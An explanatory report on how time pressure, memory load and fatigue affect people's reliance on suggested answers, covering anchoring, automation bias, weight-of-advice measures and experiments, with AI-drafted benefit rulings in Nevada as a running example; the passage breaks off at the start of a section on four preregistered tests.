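# Time pressure, workload and reliance on suggested answers

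## What is being claimed, and how it is measured

People who judge cases for a living often start from an answer that someone or something else has proposed, such as a figure on a form, a computer program's recommendation, or a decision letter that needs only a signature. This report calls all of these *suggestions*. Psychologists have long studied how numbers and advice influence people's estimates, and specialists in aviation and medicine have studied how crews and clinicians work with automatic aids. Both groups have asked whether hurry, overload and tiredness make people rely more on the suggested answer.

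### A referee with a queue

In Nevada, a worker who disputes a decision about unemployment benefits gets a hearing before an appeals referee, who takes the evidence and writes a ruling. After the pandemic the state had a backlog of more than 40,000 appeals. A simple ruling can take 15 minutes to write and a complicated one up to a day, the state employment department's chief information officer said in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). The department turned to Google for a tool that processes the hearing transcript and the evidence, finds the relevant law and drafts a decision. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, the referee signs the draft if they agree with it and otherwise revises it, in which case the department looks into the discrepancy.

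The information officer said the checking takes three to five minutes, but in March 2026 a spokesperson for the same department gave a figure of 10 to 30 minutes in The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. That article also described the rollout as still weeks away, although Route Fifty had written a year earlier as if referees already used the tool. The department's award submission, Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), claims a cut in turnaround time of up to 75% but gives no figure for how often referees reject a draft.

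A referee reviewing 20 drafts would need an hour at three minutes each, or ten hours at 30 minutes each. The contract with Google required that state workers judge nine drafts in ten correct, so a tool that just met the standard would leave about two bad drafts among the 20, and the referee would not know which two. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services told Gizmodo that the hoped-for saving "only happens if the review is very cursory". A colleague of hers added that a court reviewing the ruling cannot substitute its own view of the facts for the referee's, so a factual mistake may stay in place. These are predictions. The backlog has since shrunk, and neither side offered a count of the errors that referees catch with more or less time.

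*Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, a review of bias in medical AI, makes the usual claim that overload, complexity and fatigue worsen people's overreliance on automation. This claim has two parts: people under pressure accept more suggestions, and they detect fewer of the wrong ones. The first can be true without the second. For example, a referee who signs every sound draft and stops the only two bad ones has accepted many suggestions without missing an error. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) point out in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* that following a correct recommendation saves time that a hurried person badly needs.

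### Two effects, two errors and a remedy

The *anchoring effect* is the tendency of estimates to shift toward a number seen earlier. Suppose two groups of officials read the same file and estimate how many weeks the claimant was unfit for work. One group's form shows the number 10 and the other's shows 40. If the second group's estimates are higher, the number has acted as an anchor. Even an arbitrary number can have some effect.

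*Automation bias* concerns effort. People show it when they use automated advice, from a simple alarm to text from a language model, instead of looking for and weighing information themselves. In the standard definition, by Mosier and colleagues, they "use automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions). Automation bias overlaps with anchoring, and *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) treats a recommendation that appears together with the case as an anchor. Still, a referee who studies a draft with care can end up too close to it, which is anchoring without automation bias. If she signs the draft unread, she shows automation bias but not anchoring, because she had no opinion of her own for the draft to influence.

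Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A *commission error* is following a wrong suggestion. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and some patients got drugs they did not need. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants made both kinds of error, acting on incorrect alerts and overlooking prescribing mistakes that triggered no alert.

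Summaries are especially likely to cause omission errors. The British Home Office gives its asylum caseworkers interview summaries written by a language model. In the department's own pilot, 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or incomplete, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report by Open Rights Group, a campaign group that wants the tool withdrawn. If a summary leaves out an arrest, a caseworker who reads only the summary has no reason to look for one.

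*Verification* is checking a suggestion against the evidence before accepting it. For the Nevada referee, it means opening the statute that the draft cites and comparing the draft's findings with the transcript. During testing, the Nevada tool sometimes cited the wrong state law. Opening the statute would expose that mistake, but a quick read of the draft probably would not. Researchers can record verification directly by logging which documents a person opens, although the log does not prove that the person read them well. *Check the box!*, a study of personnel selection, treats more verification as a sign of less automation bias.

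### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, the usual experiment has three steps. The participant makes a first estimate, sees a suggestion, and gives a final estimate. Psychologists call this arrangement the judge-advisor system, and they score it with the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (suggestion − first estimate)

If the first estimate is 30, the suggestion is 50 and the final answer is 40, the weight is 10/20, or 0.5. A final answer of 30 would give a weight of 0, and 50 would give 1.

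*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 independent datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose description implied poor advice, 37% towards those with a neutral description and 48% towards those who sounded good. The average of two independent, well-meant estimates usually beats either one, so moving about halfway (a weight of 0.5) is often sensible, and most people move less than that. If the suggestions are good, then a person whose weight rises from 0.3 to 0.45 under time pressure may become more accurate.

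The formula's largest gap is that it leaves out whether the suggestion was right. A mean weight can also hide how a person used the advice. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) explain in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* that a person who ignores the advice 70% of the time and copies it outright the other 30% has a mean weight of 0.3 without ever averaging. An earlier study by Soll and Larrick found such a pattern, with peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1. Pressure could raise the mean by moving every answer slightly toward the suggestion or by adding a few cases of plain copying. The copying is more worrying when an official is deciding people's claims.

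The weight cannot be calculated when the suggestion equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of how patients with schizophrenia take advice, lost 2.33% of its answers for this reason. When the two numbers are close, small revisions can produce extreme weights. For example, a first estimate of 30, a suggestion of 31 and a final answer of 33 give a weight of 3. Researchers therefore set rules for handling such cases. For one of its summaries, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) keeps only rounds in which the suggestion and first estimate differ by at least five units, and it changes weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1. Studies with different rules can report different weights for the same behaviour.

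The formula also needs a first estimate, and an official who opens a file with a draft on top may never have made one. Making one affects how people respond to the draft, because they also anchor on their own first answer. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists this among the reasons people take too little advice. Judge-advisor experiments may therefore understate the influence of a draft that people see before they have thought about the case. When the suggestion comes first, experimenters instead compare groups that saw different numbers, or a group that saw a number with a group that saw none.

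### Overreliance rate

The common measure for choices among fixed answers, such as grant or refuse, is the *overreliance rate*, the share of wrong or inferior suggestions that a person accepts. Swaroop and colleagues had online participants prescribe medicines to sick aliens by following written rules. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a workable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Giving the AI's answer when it was inferior or wrong counted as overreliance, although the inferior medicine still earned half marks for accuracy.

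If 20 of a tool's 200 drafts are wrong, a referee who signs all the sound ones and eight of the 20 wrong ones has an overreliance rate of 40%. She has also agreed with the tool on 188 of the 200 drafts, or 94%. Agreement rates like this are not very informative alone. In the face-matching experiments of Kokje and colleagues, the AI was right in 92.5% of cases, so a participant who made no errors and one who copied every answer would both have agreed with it more than 90% of the time.

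An overreliance rate doesn't count good suggestions that a person rejects, so someone who rejects every suggestion scores 0%. Kokje and colleagues concluded that delaying the advice can reduce overreliance but also lead people to reject more correct advice. The rate also leaves out omission errors, where the aid makes no suggestion to accept. Nor does it show what the person would have done without the aid. The referee might have made some of the eight bad rulings anyway, because a case that misleads the machine may well mislead a person too. Measuring this requires a comparison group that sees no suggestions, which Swaroop and colleagues included.

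In some studies, including *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, people first make a yes-or-no decision and see the advice only if it disagrees. The rationale is that advice adds little when it only confirms a choice. This design gives a clear count of how often people switch, but it leaves out cases in which the person and the machine make the same mistake.

### Worse overall, or more dependent on the suggestion

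*Amplification* means that a suggestion has a larger effect under time pressure than without it, which statisticians call an interaction. Testing for it takes at least four groups, one for each combination of pressure or no pressure and suggestion or no suggestion. Comparing only people who saw a wrong suggestion is not enough, because those under a deadline may make more mistakes on everything. The error rates below are invented.

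| | No suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Effect of the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without pressure | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| Under pressure, with amplification | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| Under pressure, only worse overall | 30% | 50% | 20 points |

If people without time pressure make errors 20% of the time with no suggestion and 40% of the time with a wrong one, the wrong suggestion adds 20 points. If the rates under pressure are 30% and 60%, it adds 30 points, 10 more than before. If they are 30% and 50%, it still adds 20 points, and people are just worse at the task. An experimenter who looked only at errors with wrong suggestions would see a rise in both cases, from 40% to 60% or 50%, and might report both as greater reliance.

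Even in the first case, whether time pressure amplifies the effect of a wrong suggestion depends on the measure. A wrong suggestion doubles the error rate both without pressure (20% to 40%) and under pressure (30% to 60%), so measured as a ratio there is no amplification. Measured in percentage points, the effect grows from 20 to 30. The difference in points is probably the better guide for an official's caseload, because it translates directly into the number of wrong decisions.

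Interactions are also hard to detect. If each person makes one judgment, about 80 people per group are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the 20-point effect of the suggestion in the top row. Detecting the extra 10 points takes roughly 670 people in each of the four groups. Experimenters reduce the number of people needed by collecting many judgments from each participant, but a small study that finds no amplification is often only weak evidence that there is none.

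High error rates can also hide amplification. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly, but only 19.8% when the supposed AI suggested a wrong category. With about four in five of those ratings already wrong, a deadline could hardly lower accuracy much further, and a test for amplification in that group might find none for that reason alone.

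### How experimenters create pressure

The most common way to put participants under pressure is a timer. In the alien experiments, one timer counted down the whole session and another gave 60 seconds per patient, turning orange at ten seconds and red at zero. Participants could run over, whereas other experimenters stop accepting answers when time runs out. To load memory, experimenters ask people to remember a string of digits while they make a judgment and to repeat it afterwards. To divide attention, they add a second task, such as watching another display, or interrupt the work. Some experimenters make the cases more complicated; *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested both interruptions and complexity. To study fatigue, they keep volunteers awake, test staff after a night shift, or run sessions long enough to compare early cases with late ones.

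These methods may not work in the same way. A deadline leaves a person less time to check the suggestions. Holding a string of digits in memory doesn't reduce that time, but it takes up memory needed for checking. An interruption may only make a reader lose her place in the file. Lost sleep lowers alertness for the whole task, whether or not a suggestion is on the screen. Long sessions are the hardest to interpret, because by the hundredth case a person is more tired than at the first but also more practiced, including at judging how often the suggestions are right.

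## Why pressure could increase reliance, and why it might not

A person under a deadline can rely more on the suggested answer, make up her own mind faster, or postpone some cases. Researchers have offered several explanations of why time pressure, cognitive load or fatigue might make her rely on a suggestion more, and one theory implies that she often won't. The explanations differ on which pressures would matter and on whether the extra reliance is a mistake.

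### Adjustment cut short

The oldest explanation of the anchoring effect, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1974, is that people start from the number they have seen, move away from it and stop too soon. In Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich's later, more detailed account, a person checks whether the current value is plausible, shifts it a little if it isn't, and repeats this until a value seems plausible. Usually a range of values seems plausible, so people stop near the end of the range closest to the number they started from.

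Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) turned this description into a formula in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*:

adjustment after t seconds = floor(t / pause) × strength, while t is less than number × pause

adjustment after t seconds = number × strength, from then on

Here *pause* is the time each step takes, *strength* is the size of a step, and *number* is how many steps the person makes before stopping. "Floor" rounds down because an unfinished step doesn't move the estimate.

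Suppose an official has to estimate how many weeks a claimant was unfit for work. Her form shows 100, but she would find anything from 45 to 70 plausible. She lowers her estimate by 8 weeks every 5 seconds until it is plausible. After 12 seconds she is at 84. After 20 seconds she reaches 68 and stops, so more time would not change her answer. A colleague whose form shows 20 adjusts upward at the same rate, reaching 36 after 12 seconds and stopping at 52 after 20. The gap between their answers, which is the anchoring effect, is 48 weeks if both must answer at 12 seconds and 16 weeks if they have 20 seconds or more.

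If this is how people adjust, a deadline increases the anchoring effect only when it falls before the last step. Officials with 30 seconds would give the same answers as officials with five minutes if both groups had time to finish adjusting. The formula does not specify how long a pause lasts, and Röseler and colleagues point out that earlier experimenters may have used deadlines on the wrong scale, since adjustment could take milliseconds or minutes. Leaving the length open is also a weakness of the model, because its defenders can explain a failed experiment by saying that the deadline was too long.

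People might also take each step faster under a deadline. If the official's pause shrinks from 5 seconds to 3, she finishes all four steps in 12 seconds and still reaches 68. The steps may also get smaller as people go on, as Röseler and colleagues found when they reanalysed data from a price negotiation in which participants had reported each step. Suppose the official's 32 weeks of adjustment consist of steps of 14, 9, 6 and 3. A deadline that stops her after two steps then leaves her at 77, closer to 68 than the 84 she would reach with equal steps.

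Load and fatigue would act on other parts of the formula. Holding digits in memory might lengthen each pause, say to 10 seconds. The official would then need 40 seconds to reach 68, but with no deadline she would still get there. Fatigue might reduce the number of steps. An official who gives up after three would end at 76, and more time would not help her as it would help a hurried official. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* starts from a similar expectation, citing an earlier experiment in which people with depleted mental resources adjusted less. Its own test on people woken at night did not find a larger anchoring effect.

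Tests so far have given the formula little support. Röseler and colleagues found no effect of time in four preregistered experiments and concluded that researchers should drop the assumption that people adjust in one direction only. A person might move away from the number, go too far and come part of the way back, so load could change how many steps she takes without changing her final answer. It is also uncertain whether people adjust in this way from a number that someone else supplied. Epley and Gilovich at first applied the idea only to numbers that people think of themselves, such as 0°C when estimating the freezing point of vodka. Later researchers dropped the distinction, but the suggestions an official receives nearly always come from someone else.

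### Stopping when another step isn't worth the time

In that formula people stop because they have reached a plausible value. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) argue in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* that people stop because more thought would cost more than it is worth. In their model a person repeatedly considers a small random change to her current estimate. If the new value is more plausible than the old one, she adopts it. If it is only half as plausible, she adopts it half the time. Statisticians use this procedure, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, to draw samples from complicated probability distributions. After enough steps the starting point no longer influences the result, but every step takes time, so the best number of steps is the one that minimises

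total cost = expected error after t steps + γ × t

where γ is the cost of one step. The early steps remove most of the error. On average, the estimate after t steps is roughly

estimate ≈ r^t × anchor + (1 − r^t) × true value

where r, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the remaining distance that is left after each step.

Suppose again that the form shows 100 weeks, the right answer is 60, and r is 0.5. Successive steps take the official to 80, 70, 65 and 62.5, reducing her error by 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 weeks. If a step is worth her time only when it reduces the error by at least 4 weeks, she should take three steps and stop at 65. If her time becomes twice as valuable, a step must reduce the error by at least 8 weeks, so she should take two steps and stop at 70.

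Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman worked out the general result in an earlier paper, *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*. The bias that remains at the best stopping point is about c / ln(1/r), where c is the time penalty for each step, measured in units of error. For r = 0.5, this is 5.8 weeks when c is 4 and 11.5 weeks when c is 8, close to the 5 and 10 weeks in the example, where the official can only take whole steps. The remaining bias does not depend on the distance between the anchor and the truth, so people who start further away take more steps but stop with about the same bias. That bias grows in proportion to the time penalty.

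In this model, the number of steps an official should take depends on the value of time relative to the penalty for error. If a new quota doubles the value of a minute and a new audit doubles the penalty for a wrong answer, the official should take as many steps as before. Higher stakes alone should reduce anchoring, but the evidence for that is mixed. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found smaller effects or none in studies that offered incentives. The preprint version, *50 Years of Anchoring*, also reports a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants in which incentives did not reduce anchoring.

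Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues assume that people settle in advance on a number of steps that works well on average for the kinds of problem they meet, rather than making this calculation for each case. If so, an official who has worked for years under a tight quota may keep stopping early even on a quiet day. A single unusual deadline in a laboratory might also change her behaviour very little.

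A memory task raises the cost of each step because it occupies capacity that the person needs for adjusting. The earlier paper fitted the model to an experiment by Epley and Gilovich in which some participants had to remember eight letters while they made their estimates. The fitted cost per step was 0.31 for these participants and 0.18 for the others. This agrees with the model but is weak support for it, because the cost was a free parameter. The participants with letters to remember had stayed closer to their anchors, so the fit would almost inevitably give them a higher cost. Fatigue would work the same way, by making each step feel harder.

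Officials often have to either grant or refuse a claim, and a moderate bias may do no harm in such decisions. In simulations of yes-or-no predictions, Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman found that bias hardly lowered accuracy unless it pushed a person's probability estimate across 50%. Suppose a draft recommends refusal. A referee whose confidence that the claimant should win falls from 80% to 65% still grants the claim, but one whose confidence falls from 55% to 45% refuses it. If pressure increases the draft's influence, the extra mistakes should appear mainly in close cases, and an experiment that uses only clear cases could miss them.

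### A noisier judgment of one's own

Pressure may also make a person's own estimate worse, and then she has a good reason to rely on the suggestion more. Suppose the official's own estimates miss the truth with a standard deviation, roughly a typical size of error, of 10 weeks, and the suggestions do too. She combines the two by putting a weight w on the suggestion and 1 − w on her own estimate. If the two errors are independent, the variance of the combined answer (its standard deviation squared) is (1 − w)² × own variance + w² × suggestion's variance. That sum is smallest when

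weight on the suggestion = own variance / (own variance + suggestion's variance)

If her estimate and the suggestion both have a standard deviation of 10, the best weight on the suggestion is 100/200, or 0.50. If a deadline lets her read only part of the file and her estimate's standard deviation rises to 15, the best weight becomes 225/325, or 0.69. With a first estimate of 30 and a suggestion of 50, her best final answer would then be about 44 instead of 40.

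An experimenter would record a higher weight of advice under time pressure, and the official is right to rely more on the suggestion. With a weight of 0.69, her final answers have a typical error of 8.3 weeks, compared with 9.0 if she had kept the weight at 0.50 and 15 if she had ignored the suggestion. The error is still larger than the 7.1 weeks she had without the deadline, but relying more on the suggestion limited the increase.

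This gives experimenters a benchmark that the weight of advice alone doesn't provide. They can measure how much noisier estimates become under pressure in a group that sees no suggestions, then calculate how far the weight should rise. If the formula gives a weight of 0.69, people who move to 0.70 have used the suggestion well, while people who move to 0.95 rely on it too much, although both groups became more reliant. The meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues suggests that most people start with too low a weight, so a hurried group could raise its weight by more than the formula's increase and still end up closer to the best weight than before.

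How much pressure should increase reliance also depends on the quality of the suggestions. If their standard deviation is 30 weeks, the best weight on them rises only from 0.10 to 0.20 when the official's own standard deviation goes from 10 to 15. Under time pressure, a person who follows the formula relies a little more on poor suggestions and a lot more on good ones. Someone who relies equally on good and poor suggestions when hurried is not following the formula and may be saving effort.

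The formula makes two assumptions that can easily fail in an office. The first is that the errors are independent. An official and a drafting tool that both work from the same incomplete interview summary can make the same mistake, so their agreement is poor evidence that they are right. The second is that the suggestions do not err consistently in one direction. If a tool overstates recovery times by 10 weeks for one kind of injury, a weight of 0.50 on its suggestion adds 5 weeks to the final estimate, and a weight of 0.69 adds almost 7. Averaging does not remove this error, and an official who gives the suggestions more weight for reasons that are sound in other cases makes it worse.

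Lee and Morewedge (2021), in *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects*, tested how noise in people's judgments is related to anchoring in 11 preregistered experiments with 3,552 adults. They varied the noise by changing the size of the quantities, because people judge larger quantities less precisely and so find a wider range of values plausible. Participants counted dots in arrays, for example, or said how much they would pay for hotels and donuts. The anchoring effect grew with the size of the quantity. By comparing relevant with irrelevant anchors, the researchers also showed that noise enlarged the effect of an existing bias but did not create an anchoring effect by itself.

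Lee and Morewedge changed the quantities that people judged and did not put anyone under time pressure. Applying their result to a hurried official therefore requires separate evidence that deadlines, workload and tiredness make judgments noisier in the same way. This is probably true of some pressures and some people. If practice outweighs tiredness over a long run of cases, then according to the formula the official should rely on suggestions less as the day goes on. Pressure will also increase her reliance only if she notices that her judgment has become noisier. If she feels as sure of herself after two minutes with a file as after twenty, she will give suggestions the same weight as before, and her answers will be worse as a result.

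### The price of checking

With a finished draft, the question is often whether to verify it at all, and here a hurried official is in the position of a buyer whose budget has shrunk. A check is worth making if

probability that the suggestion is wrong × chance that the check catches the error × loss from an uncaught error > time cost of the check

Suppose 5% of drafts are wrong, a check catches 60% of the wrong ones, and the official would give up 100 minutes of her time to avoid signing a bad ruling. The expected gain from checking is 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3 minutes, so a 2-minute check is worthwhile. If a quota doubles the value of her time, those 2 minutes are worth as much to her as 4 were before, and the check is no longer worthwhile. Even without a quota, the check stops being worthwhile if she comes to believe that only 2% of drafts are wrong, because the expected gain falls to 1.2 minutes.

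If she checks all 100 drafts, she spends 200 minutes, catches three of the five wrong ones and signs two, an overreliance rate of 40%. If the quota leads her to check none, she signs all five and the rate is 100%. In practice officials put different values on their time and on mistakes, and some drafts look more suspicious than others, so the average rate for a group should rise more gradually as pressure increases. But a modest increase in pressure can have a large effect on people who were close to the point where they would stop checking, and none on people who were far from it.

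The 100 minutes in this example are the official's own valuation of the loss from an error. They might reflect her conscience, the trouble of a successful appeal or the risk of a reprimand, while the claimant could lose months of income. If the loss were valued at 1,000 minutes, the 2-minute check would have an expected gain of 12 minutes even at an error rate of 2%, and it would be worth doing under the quota as well. An official who stops checking may therefore be acting reasonably by her own valuation, but checking far too little by the claimant's.

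Load and fatigue affect the chance of catching an error. If tiredness halves that chance, from 0.6 to 0.3, the gain from checking falls to 1.5 minutes, so a 2-minute check is no longer worth making. An official who checks anyway, out of duty, would catch half as many wrong drafts as before.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey focused on this second kind of failure in their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They tried to connect automation bias with automation complacency, the tendency of operators to monitor an automatic system too little. In their account, both come from how people distribute attention. Operators tend to become complacent when other tasks draw their attention away from the automatic one. A person may not look at the information that would contradict the machine, or may look at it without taking it in. She can therefore check a recommendation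 and still follow it when it is wrong.

Experience with a reliable system strengthens this tendency. An operator who monitors less and suffers no bad consequences comes to believe that monitoring less is safe. In the calculation above, this lowers her perceived error rate. If she then stops checking altogether, she will rarely notice an error that could correct her estimate, which may stay at 2% after the real rate has returned to 5%.

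The attention account and the account based on the effort of checking agree on much, but they differ on what happens when errors have more serious consequences. People who skip checks because they aren't worth the effort should then start checking again. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions and training cannot prevent automation bias, and that experts are prone to it as well as beginners. If so, warning the official that errors will have serious consequences could make her check the file again without helping her see the mistake in it. On the attention account, a second task should also do more harm than a deadline, because someone with only one task can still give it her full attention, even if only briefly.

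### Working harder instead

These explanations all suggest that strong enough pressure will probably increase reliance. The psychologist Robert Hockey gave reasons to expect otherwise in his 1997 paper *Compensatory control in the regulation of human performance under stress and high workload*. Studies of noise, sleep loss and heavy workloads had commonly found that people's performance on their main task often hardly suffers. To explain this, Hockey proposed that people compare how they are doing with their goal, and when they fall short, they can try harder or lower the goal. Trying harder protects performance on the task but causes strain, and people are willing to make only so much effort.

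A referee whose daily target rises from 15 drafts to 20 might skip her break, concentrate harder and check every draft as carefully as before, so her overreliance rate wouldn't change. Hockey argued that the extra effort would have other effects. She might neglect side tasks, such as keeping her notes in order, or switch to ways of working that put less demand on memory. She might feel more strained and show bodily signs of stress. Once the pressure is off, she might also avoid effort and choose the easy option in her next task.

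The effect of pressure then depends a good deal on what the person regards as the main task. In an experiment that rewards correct answers, judging the suggestion is the whole task, so participants have good reason to protect it. In an office where supervisors count closed cases, the main task may be closing them, and checking the suggestion becomes a side task that people drop under strain. Signing a draft without opening the file is also the kind of simpler strategy that Hockey expected from people who can't or won't put in more effort.

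How long the pressure lasts also matters, because most people can try harder for 20 minutes, but few can do it for a whole day, and fewer still every day for a month. Short laboratory sessions under pressure might therefore show no extra reliance, even if people do rely more on suggested answers during a long shift or in the hour after a demanding hearing. If Hockey is right, finding no extra reliance in a short session is poor evidence about the end of a working week.

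The theory is hard to refute with reliance data alone, because it allows reliance to rise or stay level. Measuring effort as well makes it testable. If participants under pressure rely on suggestions no more than others but report much more strain, they have probably compensated by working harder. If neither reliance nor strain rises, the pressure was probably too mild for the result to be very informative. If reliance rises but strain does not, that would suggest people have lowered their goals.

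### Predictions that differ

More than one of these processes can affect the same person. A tired official's judgments may become noisier, and she may also find that checking takes more effort. Researchers could not tell which was responsible from a rise in her average weight of advice alone. They would learn more by comparing the rise for good and bad suggestions, recording which documents she opens and how much effort she reports, and testing conditions under which reliance should stay the same.

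| Explanation | Deadline | Memory load or a second task | Fatigue | No increase in reliance if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment cut short | Stronger anchoring if time runs out before the last step | Slower steps, which matter only when time is short | Fewer steps, so stronger anchoring even with unlimited time | The deadline comes after the last step, or people step faster |
| Steps that cost too much | Stronger anchoring as time becomes more valuable | Stronger anchoring, because each step costs more | Stronger anchoring, for the same reason | The cost of errors rises as much as the cost of time |
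| Noisier own judgment | Higher weight of advice, especially for good suggestions | The same, if load adds noise | The same, unless practice makes judgments steadier | Judgments get no noisier, or people don't notice that they have |
| Price of checking | Fewer checks and more wrong suggestions accepted | Fewer checks, and each one catches less | Checks catch less and feel more expensive | Errors seem frequent or costly enough to justify the time |
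| Compensatory effort | Little change at first, with more strain | Little change in the main task, while side tasks suffer | More reliance late in a long run of work or after it | People still aim for the right answer and have effort to spare |

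## Deadlines, memory load and numerical anchors

The simplest way to test these predictions is to show people an uninformative number, ask for an estimate, and vary how much time or attention they can give the estimate. In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, and then asked for the actual percentage. People's estimates leaned towards the number on the wheel. Most later experimenters have kept this sequence of a comparison followed by an estimate.

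A meaningless number has an advantage over a real recommendation in testing whether time pressure makes people rely too much on suggested answers. A hurried official can have good reason to give a competent adviser more weight, so greater reliance on a recommendation isn't necessarily a mistake. But a number from a wheel of fortune has no bearing on the right answer, so if a deadline widens the gap between estimates made after high numbers and those made after low ones, people are making a mistake.

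### Sums against the clock

The clearest positive result comes from mental arithmetic. In *Biased calculations*, Smith and Windschitl (2011) asked 75 students at the University of Iowa to add three numbers, such as 728, 136 and 545. The computer first showed a number described as randomly generated, and the students said whether the sum would be larger or smaller than that number. The correct sums were all between 1,100 and 1,900, and the numbers shown first were either between 700 and 900 or between 2,100 and 2,300. The three numbers to be added stayed on the screen for 4 seconds in one block of questions and 15 seconds in the other.

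Students could almost never add the numbers properly in 4 seconds. They got 0.2% of the sums exactly right, compared with 11.1% when they had 15 seconds. Their answers leaned towards the random number under both limits, but more strongly with 4 seconds. The random number accounted for 16% of the variation not due to differences between students under the 4-second limit and 8% under the 15-second limit. The interaction between time limit and random number was marginal (p = .07).

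A second experiment tested 32 students on harder sums, with answers between 4,000 and 8,000. The random numbers were so extreme (below 1,000 or above 11,000) that hardly anyone could take them for a hint. The number accounted for 29% of the variation at 5 seconds and 10% at 15, and this time the interaction was significant (p = .02). In both experiments the random number influenced the students even though they got about 95% of the comparisons right, and so nearly always knew whether the answer was above or below it.

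The shorter deadline might have increased anchoring only because fewer students can finish the sum in 4 seconds than in 15, and those who finish don't need an anchor. To check this, Smith and Windschitl dropped every answer within 5 units of the correct one. The interaction weakened in the first experiment (p = .13) but hardly changed in the second, because very few students had come that close under either limit. The deadline therefore seems to have increased anchoring among students who were estimating, and not only by preventing students from calculating the answer.

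It did so without cutting short any adjustment. When the time ran out, the sum disappeared but the answer box stayed, and the students could take as long as they liked to type, so they lost only time with the figures. Smith and Windschitl also doubted that anyone would start from a random number and adjust away from it while adding up three others. They thought that seeing the number makes similar numbers, or just the idea of "large" or "small", come to mind more easily, and that students draw on these when the calculation is incomplete. This is close to the account based on noisier judgments, in which a student who has only added the hundreds has a wide range of plausible answers, and the random number determines where in that range she ends up.

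The samples were small, and two experiments with p-values of .07 and .02 are a modest basis for a general claim. But unlike most anchoring tasks, this one resembles an official's work in that the answer is in the material in front of the person, and spending more time with that material gets her closer to it.

### Paying for seconds

Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, set no deadline. They charged people for time, in order to test the model in which people stop adjusting when another step costs more than it is worth. Thirty people recruited online predicted when a passenger's bus would leave, given the timetable and ten earlier departures. Six of them misunderstood the task, which left 24. For each prediction they earned

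points = 100 − error cost × error − time cost × seconds

with a minimum of zero. The error cost was either 0 or 10 points per unit of error, and the time cost was either 0 or 30 points per second, so that in the costly condition all 100 points were gone after little more than three seconds. A hundred points were worth one cent.

The experimenters inferred the anchor from the pattern of answers rather than supplying one. The pattern suggested that people started from a delay of about 7.5 minutes and covered 41% of the distance from there to the true departure time. The true time was partly random, so even someone who reasoned perfectly would not have covered 100%, and the comparison between conditions is therefore more informative than the average.

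| Share of the distance covered | Errors cost nothing | Errors cost points |
|---|---|---|
| Time costs nothing | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Time costs points | 19.6% | 42.5% |

People adjusted less when the penalty for taking time was high and more when the penalty for errors was high. When both penalties were high, they adjusted about as much as when neither was. This matches the model's prediction for someone who faces a quota and an audit at the same time.

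The 19.6% deserves less attention than the other results because participants in that condition lost points for every second but not for errors, so their best strategy was to click anywhere at once. A fairer test of time pressure compares the two conditions in which errors were penalized. There, penalizing time as well reduced the share from 57.8% to 42.5%, still a clear effect for a sample of 24.

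In a second experiment, Lieder and colleagues supplied the anchors, and people again adjusted less when time was costly and more when errors were costly. Röseler and colleagues object that the task differs so much from the usual procedure that it is hard to tell whether the effect is anchoring at all. Even if it is, a price per second differs from a deadline because it gives people a financial reason to be quick. An official with a production target has a similar incentive, though, since each case she closes quickly counts in her favour.

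### Stories, prices and hidden numbers

Röseler and colleagues' review of earlier tests includes other positive results that are harder to apply to numbers on a form. Yik and colleagues (2019) had people read stories and judge how the characters felt, using meanings rather than numbers as anchors. Some participants had a fixed time for the whole task. Time pressure increased the anchoring effect only for high anchors, and the interaction explained about 2% of the variation.

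In a 2006 experiment by Reitsma-van Rooijen and Daamen, numbers flashed too briefly for people to notice influenced their price estimates only when they were under time pressure. Röseler and colleagues later tried to reproduce this effect and could not.

Zong and Guo (2022) came closest to an everyday version of the question. They had consumers judge prices after seeing other prices, with or without time pressure, and found no difference between the groups. Chaxel looked at how long people chose to take and found that slower people were no less prone to anchoring. That is weak evidence about deadlines, because a slow person may take longer over each step. Röseler and colleagues report that none of the researchers in their review had preregistered their studies by publicly fixing their hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. Their review leaves out the arithmetic experiments.

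### Four preregistered tests

Röseler and colleagues then ran the four experiments whose failure led them to reject one-way adjustment. They used different tasks and time limits because the theory does not specify a time scale. In every experiment, they supplied the anchors and did not pay participants for accuracy.

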